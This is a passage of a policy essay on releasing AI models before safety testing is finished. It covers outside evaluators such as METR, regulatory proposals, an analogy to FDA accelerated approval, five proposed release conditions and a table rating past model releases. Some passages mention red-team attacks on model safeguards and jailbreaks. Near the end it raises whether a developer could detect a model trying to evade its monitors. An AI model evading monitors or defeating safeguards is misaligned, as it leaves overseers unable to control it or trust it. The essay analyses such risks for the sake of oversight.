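Amodei's essay proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started on these terms, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.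 Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is encouraging that METR could publish this disagreement, but the review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

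Rosenbacke and colleagues think access is only a start. Anthropic had compared its plan to bank supervision, and they reply that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for money and can order it to act. They propose paying evaluators from a common industry fund and letting them halt a short, published list of actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of ability. Each company would also say in advance which checks it must complete before its next important step. They use the term "review debt" for important questions about one model that remain open when the company trains or releases the next. A company that launches every few weeks with tests unfinished will build up this debt quickly. But the power to halt a company's actions helps only if someone uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for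 years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Coordination would deal with competition more directly. If every leading company agreed to pause when any of their models failed an important test, the careful ones would lose less by stopping. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Government support would also help answer Karpf's objection, because an agreement among companies alone would still leave the industry policing itself.

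Governments could also control releases themselves. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) suggested that regulators might eventually authorise each high-risk model on the basis of independent tests, and require more testing or stronger safeguards where the evidence fell short. Under this proposal, only companies that accepted oversight could buy large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for a similar system modelled on aviation, in which qualified outsiders would test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the order against Fable 5 that month showed why this is important. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,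 Part 2* (2026) included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in November. Such a rule would also protect Anthropic's position, because it would bind rivals too, but that doesn't make it a bad rule.

### Medicines approved before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed a form of provisional release since 1992, when it created a route called accelerated approval after patients asked for more flexibility. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

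Accelerated approval has brought patients some very good drugs early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) gives the example of pembrolizumab, now an essential treatment for several cancers.

The record on confirmatory trials is much worse, and companies faced few consequences for delays. The US health department's inspector general examined all 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021. For 104 of them, companies had not completed the trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial running past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The government's Medicare and Medicaid programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* also counted trials that companies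 had finished late, and found that more than half of the trials it examined had missed the agreed date.

*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (2023) describes one of the worst examples. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug gemtuzumab in May 2000 and required a trial, but left its design to the manufacturer. The trial began in 2004, and the researchers stopped it early because the drug showed no benefit and some patients had died from its toxic effects. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010. In 2017 the FDA approved the drug again at a lower dose, after new trials showed that it worked.

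A delay in testing can also be a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) studied 102 cancer drug approvals that eventually became permanent and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. Outsiders have similar reason to be suspicious of an overdue AI test, although the delay may be innocent, as with AISI's pause after its accident in July.

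In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more authority to make sure that confirmatory trials are under way before it approves a drug, and required companies to report progress every six months. The law also made approvals easier to withdraw, and *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) notes that companies can now appeal on a faster timetable.

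AI companies have weaker grounds for provisional release than drug companies do. A patient with a serious illness may reasonably accept an uncertain drug, and most of the risk falls on that patient. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the victims never agreed to that risk. The FDA also decides whether a drug can be sold, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Even an independent regulator doesn't guarantee sound decisions, though. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) found that the FDA had approved three of 24 sampled drugs despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers, and two of the three are now off the market.

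AI companies have one advantage because they can complete many tests in weeks. But they also replace their models quickly, so if a test runs six months late, few people may still be using the model.

### Five conditions

Releasing a model during testing can be defended if the developer has ruled out the gravest dangers at the level of access it is granting. It can do this by showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards hold under skilled attack. Bowen and colleagues explain why a developer usually needs to test the model both with and without its safeguards. If the model has dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, the developer should not release it to anyone outside the organization.

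An experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why both tests matter. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers didn't have versions without safeguards, so they could measure the models' abilities only roughly. Still, a company that knew only the first result could not have told which model was safer to host.

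| Access | What the developer should exclude first | What can reasonably wait |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Theft of the weights, and destructive or hidden actions using the access the model has | Most tests of misuse by the public |
| Selected partners | Also, serious damage to partners' systems and misuse by their staff | Attacks on filters that only the public version will have |
| Public, on the developer's servers | Also, substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Tests for minor or easily corrected failures |
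| Downloadable weights | All of these, with safeguards removed and after retraining | Nothing that could change the decision |

Testing can't exclude every harmful action before internal use, as Anthropic's experience showed, so the developer should also limit what the model can reach.

On launch day, the developer should also publish a list of unfinished tests, giving the danger each one concerns, the exact model version, the tester, and when results are expected. It can do this without revealing how the tests work. Customers could then decide whether to wait for the results.

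Each test needs a deadline, and the history of drug testing suggests that missing it should have a consequence. If the result isn't ready by then, the developer should at least stop widening access. If the test is for a grave danger, the developer should return to the previous level of access until the test is finished. The developer would then have a reason to help its testers finish, because a delay would restrict its release.

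A company that releases a model during testing should say beforehand which results would lead to which responses. A modest weakness might lead to a new filter, and a jailbreak that works reliably through every step of an attack might lead to withdrawal. This makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide afterwards that a result was minor. It also protects the company from outsiders who demand a shutdown over a small flaw.

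Finally, someone who doesn't profit from the launch should be able to invoke that response. A testing group could impose a short hold, perhaps for five days, when a result meets the published trigger, after which an independent body would confirm or lift it. The group's power should be limited because testers make mistakes, and a false alarm could interrupt hospitals and businesses. The group would need funding that the developer can't cut off in retaliation.

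### The main cases

No company is known to have given an outside tester the power to stop any of the releases below, so all of them fail the last condition. The table covers the other four conditions.

| Release | Gravest dangers excluded first? | Unfinished tests public? | Deadline or trigger? | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Mostly, because the model was weak | In outline | No clear trigger | Yes, though OpenAI could reverse none of the stages |
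| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | No, the joint board had not approved it | No | None known | No |
| GPT-4o text model, 2024 | Probably, by a wide margin | No | A fallback model, for problems found before launch | On danger, yes; on process, weakly |
| Deep research, 2025 | Mostly | Announced without details | About a month, before wider access | Largely |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Partly by inference from an older model | No | None known | Weakly |
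| Grok 4, 2025 | Not on record | No | None known | No |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | For biology, through safeguards | Yes, on whether it needed ASL-3 | No deadline | For biology, but not for misalignment |
| Mythos Preview, internal, 2026 | No | No | None known | Not with so much access |
| Mythos Preview, partners, 2026 | Partly, by choosing the users | Partly | None known | Yes, for defensive work |
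| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Mostly, with one attack on the safeguards unresolved | Yes | No | Nearly |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | For hacking, through safeguards | Partly | None known | More for hacking than for misalignment |

Some of these judgements are close. GPT-4o passes the test on danger mainly because it was far below OpenAI's thresholds. The same one-week process would be hard to defend for a model near them. The evidence for Astra's safeguards against hacking was much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI could detect a model trying to evade its monitors.

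The Fable 5 release could have met the missing conditions with little extra burden. Anthropic could have set a deadline three weeks after launch for AISI to finish its attack on the safeguards, and announced that it would send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 if AISI produced a complete attack. AISI could have had the right to order that switch. When Amazon then reported its much smaller finding, Anthropic and the government would have had an agreed standard to judge it by, and officials would have had an option short of asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.
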